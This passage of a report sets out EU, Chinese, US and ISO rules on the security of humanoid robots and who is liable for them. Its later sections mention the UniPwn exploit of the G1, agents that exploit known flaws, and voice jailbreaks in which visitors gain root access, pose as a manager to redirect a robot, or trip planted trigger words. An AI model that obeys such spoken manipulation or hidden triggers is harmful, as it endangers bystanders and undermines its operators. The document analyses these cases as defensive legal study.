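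*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July, and the change took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, explains that the amendment removes machinery from the Act's direct technical duties for high-risk systems and leaves those requirements to machinery law. Under the amendment, AI that only assists users or adds convenience has no safety function. That describes the conversation programs of most greeter robots, even though visitors can misuse them to cause movement.

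### What operators must do

European law is fairly clear about who has to do what before an accident. Libero's *Robot umanoidi cinesi nelle aziende europee* calls responsibility a grey area between the foreign maker, the local integrator and the company that uses the robot, but that applies to who pays afterwards.

| Duty in the EU | Who has it | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited flaws and inform users | Maker | Since 11 September 2026 |
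| Protect safety software and record interventions | Maker | From 20 January 2027, for new robots |
| Fix flaws throughout the support period | Maker | From 11 December 2027, for new robots |
| Check the maker's assessment, safety marking and documents | Importer; distributors check the marking and documents | Similar duties now, the new ones from 20 January 2027 |
| Keep work equipment safe for staff | Operator, as employer | Now |
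| Report a leak of personal data, usually within 72 hours | Operator, if it decides how the data is used | Now |
| Manage cyber risks and report significant incidents | Operators in sectors such as health and energy, mostly larger ones | Now, through national laws |

A company that brings robots in from China and rents them out would probably count as an importer, since the Machinery Regulation treats supplying a product for use on the market as making it available, with or without payment. An importer must check that the maker has done its assessment, and must put its own contact details on the robot or with it.

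An operator can also legally become the maker by substantially modifying a robot, which means making a change that the maker didn't plan, that creates or increases a danger, and that requires certain new protective measures. A company that unlocked movements its robot's firmware forbids, and then needed new measures to keep the robot stable, would itself have to assess and certify the robot. Rewriting the system prompt of a guide robot that can only talk and point would probably not count as a substantial modification. Private owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt, so hobbyists who unlock cheaper Unitree models don't become makers.

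### China: an identity for each humanoid

China has set up a register that gives each humanoid a digital identity, which links the machine to a record much as a chassis number does for a car. That could help police return a stolen robot or a maker find every unit in a recall. It could also help a renter, if the record shows repairs, changes of owner and firmware versions and people keep it up to date. The identity doesn't stop tampering. A robot with altered firmware keeps its number, and the register would reveal the change only if someone compared the robot's software with a trusted entry.

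Standards in China are either mandatory or recommended, and that status matters more than a standard's title. In early 2026 a committee under the industry ministry published a framework of standards for humanoids, with a branch on safety and ethics. A framework mostly sets out which standards to write, so it doesn't show a buyer that a robot has passed a security test.

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Makers must also repair the flaws promptly and tell users who may be affected. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before the maker offers a fix, or pass unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the maker. Makers have to tell European authorities only about flaws that attackers are exploiting, so Chinese authorities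 may learn about flaws in Unitree robots earlier. Operators outside China get no access to the reports to the ministry.

### The United States

The United States appears to have no federal law in force that sets security requirements specifically for humanoids. General laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose security practices are deceptive or unfair. Makers of consumer products must report serious hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours. Employers have a general duty to protect staff from recognised dangers.

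California's law on connected devices, in force since 2020, most directly addresses the flaws found in robots. It requires makers to give any device with an internet or Bluetooth address reasonable security features. If people can log in to the device from outside the local network, the maker can comply by giving each unit its own password or by requiring the user to set a new one before first use. A default password printed in a public manual meets neither condition, but whether a particular robot breaks the law depends on how people can reach its login. The duty falls on the maker, and only public prosecutors can enforce it.

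Proposals in Congress have focused on robots' country of origin. If enacted, the American Security Robotics Act, which senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced in 2026, would bar federal agencies from buying humanoids and other ground robots from companies linked to China and other rival states. The bill wouldn't stop shops from buying these robots or require American makers to sign their firmware.

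### Robot safety standards

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects safety. They cover an intruder who can raise an arm's speed, but not one who copies camera recordings. The standard is for industrial settings, so it doesn't cover a robot greeter in a shop. ISO 13482, for service robots, is closer to that use.

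Neither deals fully with a machine that falls when its motors lose power. This makes security harder to specify, because cutting the power, a common response to a suspected intrusion, isn't safe. ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance to stay upright. Until it is published, no maker can claim to meet it, and its wording on security can still change. It also won't automatically cover robots in shops or homes.

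ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. A buyer can name them in a purchase contract and ask which parts the maker tested.

### Does a certificate go stale?

In July 2026 Mayoral-Vilches argued that the Cyber Resilience Act will certify a kind of security that no longer lasts. The Act asks makers to run a sound process, since nobody can promise flawless software. In his view that works only while four things are true:

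1. Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
2. A maker can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale.
3. Attacks are rare enough to notice.
4. Repairs keep pace with discoveries.

He thinks the Act can still work if the first fails, because makers can start with the most dangerous flaws and document their choice. If the others fail, a robot can pass every check and become easy to attack a week later, even though nobody has modified it. The Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification of the product, and a cheaper attack tool doesn't count as a modification.

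His evidence includes a 2025 contest held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, where automated systems found 86% of the planted flaws and 18 real, previously unknown ones in 54 million lines of code, for about $152 per task. He also reports a less impressive result from 2024, when an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws with their descriptions but 7% without them.

He proposes certificates that remain valid only while an AI agent keeps testing and defending the product. His employer, Alias Robotics, sells the Robot Immune System, which does this kind of work, and much of his evidence came from the company's tools. A law along these lines would create customers for Alias Robotics, which is a reason to look for independent support but doesn't refute his argument.

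The certificate is only part of what the Act requires. A maker also has to update its risk assessment and find and repair flaws throughout the support period, so if a flaw is discovered a week after sale, the maker has to start work on it at once. Mayoral-Vilches describes the Act as closer to continuous risk management than to a promise of zero defects.

His humanoid test isn't an example of a certificate becoming outdated either. The G1 was compromised through UniPwn, which had been public since September 2025, so a maker selling that robot under the Act's main rules would have had trouble meeting the ban on known exploitable flaws in the first place. Most published robot flaws are similarly basic, such as missing logins, default passwords and unsigned firmware. One competent inspection could find them, which would make it worth doing even if researchers discovered new flaws the next year.

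Mayoral-Vilches's argument is stronger for robots that outlive their support period, and for flaws that only new hardware can fix, such as in the G1's LoRa radio. Regular retesting would help in both cases, and the law could require it without prescribing an AI agent. No product has yet gone through the Act's full regime, so the dispute is about a forecast. He expects public challenges to one-time certificates once an AI agent compromises a group of compliant, unmodified products. He will count that prediction as wrong if the first review of the Act still treats those certificates as adequate despite documented mass attacks.

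### A visitor who only speaks

Computer-misuse laws generally punish people for getting into a computer without authority, and they rarely specify the means of access. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make a computer perform any function intending to gain access to a program or data, while knowing that the access is unauthorised. Speaking to a robot can make its computer perform a function, so a person could commit this offence by voice alone.

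Proving what a visitor knew is harder, because an operator who puts a talking robot in a shop invites people to ask it for things. A visitor who asks it to dance has done nothing wrong, but one who recites a sentence prepared to give them root access has plainly gone beyond the invitation. The case is less clear when a visitor claims to be the manager and persuades the robot to leave its post. A sign listing what visitors may not ask for would make it easier to prove that they knew they lacked permission.

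The law differs in other countries. An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to punish unauthorised access that breaches a security measure, at least in serious cases, but it is debatable whether a system prompt counts as such a measure. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. That rule would be hard to apply to a jailbreak that only makes a robot say or do something foolish. No court appears to have decided a case of tampering by voice alone.

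Ordinary criminal and civil law may matter more if someone gets hurt. A person who deliberately uses speech to make a robot hit a bystander can be liable for the injury, much as if they had used any other machine. A visitor who accidentally says a planted trigger word doesn't intend any harm, so the blame would shift towards whoever planted it.
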